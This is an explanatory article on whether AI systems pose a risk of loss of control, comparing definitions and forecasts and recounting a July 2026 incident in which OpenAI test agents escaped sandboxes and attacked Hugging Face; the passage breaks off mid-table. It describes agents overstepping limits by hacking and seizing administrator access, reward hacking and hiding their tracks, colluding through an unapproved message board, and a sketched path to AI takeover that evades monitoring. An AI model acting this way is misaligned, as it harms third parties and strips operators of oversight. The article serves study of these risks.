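# Do current AI systems pose a risk of loss of control, and what would follow for policy?

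## What it means to say an AI system poses a risk of loss of control

Loss of control, in writing about artificial intelligence, is a state in which AI systems act outside the direction of the people responsible for them, who can regain control only with difficulty or not at all. The idea is older than the systems. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good attached a condition to his prediction that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make: the machine would have to be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Lawmakers in California, the US Senate and the European Union have since taken the subject up. Then in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as running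 programs, and does not only answer questions.)

Two people who agree on every fact of the July break-in can still disagree about whether the AI systems in use in December 2026 pose a risk of loss of control. One may count any failure to direct a system as loss of control, while the other counts only a failure that nobody can undo.

### What the leading definitions count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, defines loss of control narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". If a thief copied a model and ran it, this would not count as loss of control, because the thief would still direct the model even though the developer had lost it.

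The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a loss that people could reverse at enormous expense would count. The new wording includes such losses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction but might leave humanity permanently marginalized.

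Bengio and colleagues exclude from this definition everyday failures in which current AI systems produce outputs that nobody wanted. They also exclude "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens, without any system working against them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly. Its definition, quoted in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the danger of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model. It lists possible sources of this danger, including deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, and the autonomous creation of other AI systems. It does not specify how long the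 loss must last or how much harm it must do.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, think that even an ordinary mishap arguably counts as loss of control. Their examples are a model that cheats to get a high score on a test, and a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In both cases people failed to direct the system reliably. Under the 2025 edition of the International Report, the database case would not count, because regaining control was simple. One could also fairly reply that a single disobeyed instruction is not the loss of an ability, and that the people in both cases could still modify the model or switch it off. But the definition joins its three verbs (direct, modify, switch off) with "or", and nobody has ever been able to direct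 a language model with full reliability, so the broad reading is hard to rule out.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control in terms of the operator, the company or person who runs a system and is responsible for directing it. It describes a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" the results. Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends on what the operator can do. Suppose a company can no longer stop its agent, but a cloud provider in another country switches it off within the hour. For that hour the company would arguably have lost control in the Institute's sense, but hardly in the International Report's, since somebody else could easily stop the agent.

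In the Institute's scheme, present failures count as warnings. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors list seven signs, such as deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They also give a scale from level 0 (no signs anywhere) through level 1 (signs only in research settings) to level 5 (operators' means of control fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale). They say all seven signs have already appeared in experiments or products. But they also write that there is no hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, and they decline to say which level the world is at. They published in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

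After that intrusion, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used a definition closer to the EU's in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signals in the Noise* that a definition this broad technically covers both a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the globe.

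*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that most of this literature never defines control itself. It argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an agent that crashes the tools its operators use to steer it leaves them without control, even though it has not taken over anything.

### Grades of loss

Stix and colleagues proposed grading loss of control by degree instead of setting a single threshold. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They rated each scenario on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

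Stix and colleagues call the mildest grade of loss of control deviation, which covers events that do some harm but stay below national scale. A bounded loss of control does severe damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. A strict loss of control is permanent and of the greatest severity, and the case they have in mind is human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in losses. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011 for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

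Three invented cases show how the sorting goes.

In one example of a deviation, an agent told to fix a bug deletes a retailer's customer database. Engineers stop the agent and restore a backup, and the retailer loses a day's sales.

In a bounded loss of control, for example, AI agents at a firm that processes card payments might copy themselves across its network. Engineers would need three weeks to find and remove every copy, and the interrupted payments would cost the economy $3 billion.

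In one example of a strict loss of control, AI agents spread to computers in dozens of countries and seize the power and communications that people would need to remove them. People never remove them, and humanity does not survive.

The definitions classify the same cases differently. The entries below are based on a plain reading of each text, and a lawyer could dispute several of them.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
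| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted database | No | Arguably yes | No, if a backup exists |
| Agents removed after three weeks | Yes, if $3 billion is "extremely costly" | Yes | Yes, while it lasted |
| Agents nobody can remove | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Small changes to the stories move them between grades. If the self-copying agents were in a small firm and did $2 million of damage, the event would fall below the dollar threshold, even though removing them would be just as hard. If the agents that nobody can remove only mined cryptocurrency on a few thousand old servers, they would be permanent but nowhere near strict loss of control. The severity of a loss does not always match how long it lasts, and the grades do not handle that well. This is partly because the scenarios gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes.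 They call the boundaries approximate and invite others to improve on them.

The formula for each axis is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, the cost of the worst scenario, scores 100. The $1.4 billion line scores 62. The least costly of the twelve scenarios costs $30 billion and scores about 71, so none of them is a deviation. The literature describes disasters, but a wiped database, the kind of incident people can actually study, falls far below the line. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, argues that conflating the grades risks overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

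### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) lists three factors that would all have to be present for any grade of loss of control to occur.

Capability is what a system would succeed at if it tried. The relevant abilities include hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans, and copying itself to new machines. Propensity is how likely the system is to try something in a given situation. Opportunity is what the system's access and its operators' safeguards allow it to do. The International Report calls this last factor an "enabling deployment environment". The most important features of that environment are how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do.

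An AI agent that could break out of its company's network causes no loss of control if it never tries. An agent that tries every day but loses track of its plan halfway through, as agents often did on long tasks when Bengio and colleagues were writing, sets off alarms but doesn't escape. An agent that is both able and inclined to escape still has no way out if it runs on a machine with no connection to anything else and people check its output carefully. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that loss of control is a property of the whole system in which a model operates, not of the model alone.

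The factors are not fully separate, because a capable enough system can create its own opportunities. It might find a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside) or manipulate an employee into granting it more access, a danger that Stix and colleagues raise for future systems. An operator who considers only the permissions formally granted to a strong model will underestimate the opportunities available to it.

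Propensity does not require a hostile plan either. The usual worry is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A person could also direct a system to undermine control, and Stix and colleagues allow for malfunctions that involve no misalignment. Propensity is also harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

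### Putting a probability on it

For a loss that people cannot reverse, the factors fit into a product:

P(loss) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(irreversible | attempt and success)

The vertical bar means "given". An attempt is any course of action that would take the system outside its operators' direction, whatever the cause. Success means getting past the safeguards. The equation is an application of the chain rule of probability, so it isn't in dispute, but it helps identify what people disagree about.

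Suppose that in one year the chance that at least one agent makes a serious attempt is 0.5, the chance that such an attempt gets past the safeguards is 0.1, and the chance that people then cannot undo the result is 0.01. Someone who counts every successful breach as a loss of control would put the risk at 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 20, while someone who counts only irreversible losses would put it at 1 in 2,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 100 only because the two people define loss of control differently.

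An AI system's propensity mainly affects how likely it is to attempt to escape human control, while its capability and opportunity mainly affect whether the attempt succeeds and whether the effects last. Among safeguards, better training lowers the chance of an attempt, isolation and monitoring lower the chance that it succeeds, and backups and rehearsed shutdowns lower the chance that the damage is permanent.

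The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Safeguards' record against clumsy attempts is poor evidence of how they would do against careful ones. Suppose testers find that a model makes attempts in 1% of runs and that the safeguards stop 99% of those. This implies that an attempt succeeds in 1 in 10,000 runs, but a model that waited for a good moment would make few attempts and succeed at many of them. Similarly, a system that has just got past its safeguards is probably better than average at resisting removal, so the chance of irreversibility has to be estimated for systems of that kind.

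The risk also depends on how many times a system is run. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a million independent runs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Runs of the same model are not fully independent, because the copies share dispositions, so breaches may come in clusters.

Nobody has good numbers to put into the equation, and Stix and colleagues say explicitly that they offer none. Irreversibility is the hardest term to estimate, because people managed to stop most of the incidents that can be studied in detail.

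### Three readings of the claim

Someone who holds that current systems pose a risk of loss of control may mean that control has already failed in limited ways. This is the easiest reading to establish, because it can be checked against incident reports, server logs, and outside investigations of episodes like the July intrusion. Bollinger and colleagues cite a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, working on a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt the production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. They also cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which reviewed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising 4.9-fold over the period. Users share the conversations that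 strike them, and more users were probably running agents by the end, so the count is better evidence that such behaviour occurs than that it has become five times as common.

A much stronger claim is that people could now lose control of an AI system and be unable to regain it. Useful evidence would come from tests of whether models can copy themselves, obtain computing power and resist removal, and from data on how often they attempt these things outside tests. Drills would also help, by showing whether companies and cloud providers can shut the models down. A contained incident is evidence both for and against this claim, since it shows that an attempt made some progress and that recovery worked on that occasion.

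In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rejected the claim on this reading, stating that "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". Bengio and colleagues argued that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to pose such a risk, and that they had been observed resisting shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. Some of this evidence was already old. The self-replication results in the report's charts came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are several generations behind the models of December 2026. The reasoning may still hold, but the report's judgement cannot settle whether today's systems pose a risk.

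The remaining possibility is that current systems make a later failure more likely, even if none of them could cause one. The product in the equation could be close to zero for today's systems while their use raises every term for later systems. The most discussed way this could happen is through AI research. Companies use models to write code, run experiments and check other models, so a fault in today's model could pass unnoticed into the training or monitoring of its successor. In June 2026 Apollo Research published a map of the pathways from this kind of automation to loss of control. The risk could also grow more slowly, as operators give useful agents more and more access until the conditions for a serious loss are in place and only a trigger is missing. Apollo Research calls this a "state of vulnerability". Bollinger and colleagues found in their expert interviews that people review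 an agent's output less critically as the agent proves useful. The relevant evidence would be how much research AI does, how much of that work anyone checks, whether checkers catch deliberately planted faults, and whether bad dispositions carry over from one model to the next.

Careful sources often accept one reading and reject or suspend judgment on another, so quoting them as a plain yes or no misrepresents them. Bengio and colleagues denied that current AI systems pose an immediate risk, then immediately wrote that "decisions made today will shape whether future systems do." The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the July intrusion as a real case in which a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment came together. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to take the uncertainty as a sign that systems will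 stay controllable.

### Which systems are current

"Current systems" has to mean the most capable models in use, including those that companies run internally and have not released. One reason is that a survey of released products alone could miss the cases that did most to revive the question. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet and hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

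Companies also train and test models before releasing them, so the strongest systems at any given time are likely to be unreleased. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal agent may have access to the company's training code, its other agents and the files that store its models, possibly before the company has finished its pre-release tests and filters.

Outsiders mostly have evidence about released models. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. The problem is worse for unreleased models, which almost nobody outside the company can examine.

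## Four answers to whether current systems pose the risk

Published answers to whether current AI systems pose a risk of loss of control fall into roughly four groups. Some people hold that control has already failed in limited ways and that AI companies are not managing the problem adequately. Others think today's systems could not cause an irreversible loss of control, but that systems a few months or years away might. A third group thinks the risk exists but stays low while safeguards are running. Some sceptics see AI as a tool that people can control, and its failures as engineering failures.

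The same people can give several of these answers. Anthropic rates the risk from its newest model as low, while its chief executive warns of a possible disaster within a year. These views are consistent because a risk can be low now and become high soon. OpenAI's account of the July break-in contains support for three of the four answers.

### Control has already failed in limited ways

The best evidence for this answer comes from the company it embarrasses. In August 2026 OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The argument goes like this:

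1. Agents got past the controls that should have held them, worked together through channels nobody had approved, and attacked another company. No human told them to.
2. Their operator did not understand what was happening in time. A team at OpenAI saw signs of it in late May. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it.
3. OpenAI is not alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.
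4. So control has already failed in limited ways, and the companies cannot yet be confident of preventing or even noticing the next failure.

The facts about OpenAI are solid. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios also read the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

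OpenAI's own wording is more careful than "warning shot" suggests. It describes the incident in one passage as evidence of what agents can do "without proper safeguards", and in another as a sign that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It also writes of its models reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control", which suggests that real loss of control is still to come. The company concedes the facts but does not say that it lost control in July. By contrast, *a big week for ai denialism*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, says outright that "OpenAI lost control of its models". This is mostly a dispute about definitions. The July incident counts as loss of control under the EU's broad definition, but probably not under the International Report's, since OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them.

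Josh Engels worked on safety at Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he left for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes him as saying "There are no adults in the room" and reports that he is increasingly convinced the field does not have the situation under control. Engels has long put the chance of AI loss of control above 20%. He held that view before July, and the article gives no date for it, so it is not an estimate for the systems in use now.

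Engels draws a narrower conclusion from the recent incidents. As Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, he does not think they were especially dangerous in isolation. He thinks they matter because they show that current systems are not aligned enough for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. His view implies that today's systems make a later failure more likely, but not that anyone could permanently lose control of them.

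Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related judgement about the whole industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His standard is for further scaling, so a lab could fall short of it and still run its present models safely.

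There may also be failures that the public doesn't know about. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, argues (in 刘's report) that the public found out about the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had reached the public internet. If agents misbehaved entirely inside a company's network, outsiders might never hear of it. Benton also writes that it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has had nothing as severe (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). That may be right, but one severe incident among a handful of companies is too small a sample to separate luck from better practice.

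Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, fits this answer less well than the others do. In a personal essay that Axios quotes, he describes "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, until they resemble "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". He thinks "a genuine loss of control event" is entirely possible if nobody acts. The word "genuine" suggests he doesn't think what happened in July was one. He is warning about what agents could become, which puts him closer to the people who worry mainly about the next generation of systems.

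### Current systems fall short, but close successors may not

Amodei gives the simplest version of this argument. The July agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But they were badly misaligned, and a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities "could have caused catastrophic damage". Capabilities are now growing much faster, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He therefore worries that, 6 to 12 months on, a swarm like July's might be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

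Damage of $300 billion scores about 78 on the cost scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, well above the 62 at which a bounded loss of control begins. But a botnet that people could eventually clear away would still be a bounded loss, so Amodei's forecast does not predict an unrecoverable one. The forecast is also about what AI will be able to do. To predict an actual botnet, one must also assume that misalignment stays near its July level while capability rises, and OpenAI has been training its models against this sort of behaviour since the incident. Amodei does not say that such training will fail. The worry is that capability may grow faster than the training improves.

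His company, Anthropic, has written more mildly about the acceleration. Its *When AI builds itself* says only that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems".

Ajeya Cotra's answer started from what the July agents were trying to do. She was one of the outside investigators, from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, who studied the agents' behaviour and motivations. At first she assumed that a few agents had broken out of their sandboxes separately, but by the end of the investigation she thought the incident was far more severe than she had expected.

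Cotra's starting point was the typical publicly known case of reward hacking from six months earlier. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a single agent might edit the tests its code had to pass, or open an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on schemes to undermine the scoring process and cover their tracks. Cotra wrote that, measured from that starting point, July felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The takeover she had in mind would begin with agents taking over the AI company itself.

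Cotra's 50% is a judgment of distance, not the probability of a takeover. She lists four dimensions: how many agents are involved, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-running their misaligned goals are, and how deceptive they are. None of these has a unit of measurement, and the second half of the distance could be much harder than the first, or easier. All four also mainly describe propensity, so an agent could reach the far end of each and still lack the skill to take over anything.

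Cotra's separate forecast about skill is easier to check. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that in six months, by the end of February 2027, frontier agents will likely be able to establish a rogue deployment. METR uses this term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Her forecast is only about what agents will be able to do. She did not predict that they would set up a rogue deployment by then, or take over the world.

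From there she sketches how things could go:

1. Agents make another jump like July's in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and try very hard to keep a covert, lasting deployment inside the company.
2. They have the skill to do it, and succeed.
3. The swarm draws in newer and more capable models, tries to align them with its own interests, and compromises the company's security and monitoring.
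4. The newer models strengthen the deployment, expand it, and compromise more of the company's infrastructure.
5. The company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until the swarm fully controls the company and the development of future AI.
6. Governments and militaries have by then come to depend on these systems, and the swarm uses that dependence to seize hard power.

The early part of this path extrapolates from real events. The July agents cooperated at length without permission, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and sometimes disguised the commands they ran. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra herself says they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. It would be new for a swarm to try to stay hidden from people for months.

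The recruitment of later models is conjecture. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another, but this is a weak precedent, and Cotra gives no example of agents trying to shape how a successor is trained. The last two steps also depend on people. Companies would have to hand over most of their work to AI systems without checking it well enough to find the swarm, and governments would have to rely on the same systems. This is not far-fetched, since companies are already delegating more. Cotra writes that the later part of the path "seems plausible".

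The chance of completing a six-step path depends heavily on the chance of each step. If every step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole path has a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% per step, the figure is under 2%. Cotra assigns no numbers. Multiplying several doubtful-looking steps together can understate the risk, because a swarm that has already beaten the company's monitoring is probably good at what comes next. The calculation also leaves out other ways to reach a takeover.

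Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, expects trouble over a longer period. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Several more generations of models could appear in three years, so his warning is mainly about future models, but the fault he describes is in how companies train models now.

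In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The forecasts concern different things, though they are easy to confuse.

| Forecaster | What the forecast says | Period it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, August 2026 | Agents will likely be able to set up a rogue deployment | To February 2027 |
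| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm could be able to take over the internet with a botnet | To between March and September 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | High risk of an AI takeover | To November 2029 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans | To September 2036 |

Cotra and Amodei forecast what AI systems will be able to do, while Christiano and Hubinger forecast what will happen. The forecasts of ability could come true without any harm if the agents never made the attempt or if somebody stopped them. Seeing no incident in spring 2027 would therefore not prove Cotra wrong. It might not even show that no such deployment existed, since the deployment in question would be covert.

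Cotra, Amodei and Christiano see the start of a failure in today's models, or in how companies build them, and they think later models could complete it. None of these four people claims, in these statements, that humanity could already permanently lose control of today's models.

### The risk is present but low while safeguards are running

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low, according to the security publication Help Net Security. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5, launched in June.

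"Unsafe high-stakes behaviour" differs from loss of control because staff could reverse some unsafe actions within hours. But a model could hardly escape its operators permanently without behaving unsafely, so if the rating is right, the risk of an unrecoverable loss of control from this model should also be low.

According to this answer, training and monitoring reduce the chance that an attempt both happens and succeeds, as long as these safeguards are in place.

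OpenAI does not call the risk low, but its investigation produced some of the best quantitative evidence for this view. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same kind of hacking tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. The July agents had run without those protections and without chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now deploys would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

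Both results should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, catching July's agents is an easy test for it. Future agents may misbehave in ways that nobody has tuned a monitor to find, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

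A hundredfold drop also helps less than it seems to when a company runs very many agents. Suppose 20% of runs would attack the infrastructure without the protections, and 0.2% would with them. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one attacks despite the protections is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. One run may be enough to start trouble if agents can pass on what they find, as the July agents did. Still, a single monitored attacker is much easier to handle than hundreds of unmonitored ones at once.

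Anthropic's rating also has weaknesses. The company has a strong commercial interest in releasing the product it is assessing. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

People who give this answer reject the claim that current models are likely to cause an unrecoverable loss of control. They can still accept that control has already failed in limited ways, and Anthropic has published an account of its own incidents. Whether current models make a later failure more likely is a separate question, which a low risk rating for one model does not settle.

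This answer also depends heavily on the condition about safeguards. In July the protections existed, but OpenAI had not switched them on for those evaluations, partly because it wanted to find out what the models could do without them. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, so the condition is more likely to hold there than it was in the summer. The requirement doesn't apply to other companies, or to people who download a capable model and run it without any monitor.

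### AI is a tool that people can control

The best-known statement of this view is older than the incidents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and hold that keeping control requires no technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense. Their case for continued control goes roughly as follows:

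1. The benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and less from the development of new methods.
2. Deployment is slow where mistakes are costly, because organisations need to know that a system is reliable before they depend on it.
3. Organisations also have a commercial reason to keep control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.
4. So control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more of human work will consist of controlling AI.

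Narayanan and Kapoor support the point about slowness with examples. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make consequential decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. When the health software company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, the tool missed two thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The program AlphaZero learned to play games by practising against itself for a few hours, but a similar loop of driving and improvement took more than two decades for self-driving cars because each round had to be safe.

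They present all of this as the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it. In their view, current systems could not cause an unrecoverable loss of control. That view allows for accidents, since normal technologies have them too.

The July incident is awkward for the argument because it happened during development. No hospital or bank had decided to trust the agents, and no customer was using the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had never intended to release. Adopters' caution protects people only from systems that reach the adopters. If an AI company running agents on its own network counts as deployment, then deployment isn't slow everywhere, because AI companies adopt their own models very quickly, and Cotra's path depends on those companies.

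The commercial argument has a similar gap, because a company that would never sell a model known to break out of sandboxes may still run it internally to measure what it can do or to speed up research.

Since July, a different kind of sceptic has drawn more attention. Platformer describes social media users who dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt, arguing that a company seeking investment benefits from seeming to have a fearsome model. Platformer calls this ridiculous, pointing out that law enforcement got involved and that OpenAI took several days to notice. Hugging Face also went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, which counts against a stunt. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't support the stunt theory, so the theory's flaws don't weaken their argument.

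A much better sceptical case starts from the conditions OpenAI set up. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes that OpenAI had explicitly prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The model was already strong at hacking, and OpenAI turned off the usual protections and put it in a sandbox connected to a service that could reach the internet. Some of the hacking tasks may have had no solution. On this reading, the agents did what such software does under those conditions, and the remedy is better isolation and monitoring, much as it would be for any dangerous laboratory equipment.

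OpenAI's account supports parts of this. Reward hacking is an old problem. A decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The July agents were also less formidable than the word "swarm" implies. They got in each other's way, and they misjudged how OpenAI would grade them, so none of their work on Hugging Face improved their scores.

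The prompt does not explain why some agents attacked Hugging Face, which is a difficulty for the engineering reading. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit particular test programs, and at least one wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. A few other agents in similar conditions saw the same opportunity and declined, and it is hard to attribute that difference to the sandbox alone. Calling a loss of control an engineering failure also does not show that people could reverse it.

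刘 argues more generally that the deception and evasion people cite often appear in extreme environments that researchers have deliberately constructed, and that nobody can infer from such behaviour that humanity faces extinction within a few years. This is a fair criticism of much of the laboratory evidence, but it applies less well to what happened in July, when OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and had not set out to provoke disobedience.

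### Where the four answers part

Serious proponents of all four answers can accept the same account of what happened in July, but they disagree about what it is evidence of. Engels, Cotra and Amodei treat it mainly as evidence about the models, which cooperated against their instructions when a task was hard enough. Those who favor the engineering reading treat it mainly as evidence about OpenAI's network and its missing monitors. OpenAI's hundredfold figure gives some support to both readings, since the models had the tendency and the protections greatly reduced it.

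They also disagree about what the systems could do. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to hide inside an AI company by February 2027, and Amodei fears that agents could soon keep control of the internet despite everyone's efforts to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds only if real-world obstacles keep slowing failures enough for people to notice and correct them before they spread. Direct tests of whether agents can copy themselves, obtain computing power and resist removal are better evidence on this question than any general view of technology.

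People disagree most sharply about what the systems would do, because they disagree even about whether behaviour is getting better or worse. 刘 reports that Engels thinks AI has been getting less aligned over time. Anthropic's sandbox results, however, improved more than tenfold in about five months. Both could be right if models' ability to recognise tests is improving faster than their behaviour. When a model recognises a test, we can't tell from the result which of the two has improved.

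## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and what it is evidence of

The July intrusion is the best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their operator's direction. OpenAI has published a timeline with entries timed to the minute, and outside investigators have studied the agents' written reasoning. People still disagree about what kind of failure it was, and the answer affects what to expect from other current systems and what would prevent a repeat.

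### From the first note to the disclosure

OpenAI runs much of its training and testing in sandboxes without internet access. It still let agents install software from Artifactory, a store of software packages that it hosted on its research network. Agents in separate sandboxes shared this store, and most of the problems began there.

On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's technical report lists this as the first message between agents. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at the company had approved.

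On 26 May agents found a way onto the internet through the store, partly by using information from the message board. A month later, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. They used it until 4 July, when the volume of their activity knocked the store offline. Security staff discovered the compromise on 5 July and had a rebuilt store running by 6 July, with the known holes closed. The rebuild wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

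Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were online again through a different flaw, and later that day they set up a new message board. On 9 July they took over a workspace belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Then they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

- On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online, and posted them on the board.
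- Early on 11 July agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal credentials. By late afternoon they were running their own commands there.
- On 12 July they reached administrator-level access on several clusters, which are groups of linked servers.
- On 13 July Hugging Face shut them out.

By then they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

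The agents then targeted OpenAI's own network again. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control of it. At 12:03 that day, a security alert finally led OpenAI to the agents. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

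OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before that.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July outage still did not know about the board |
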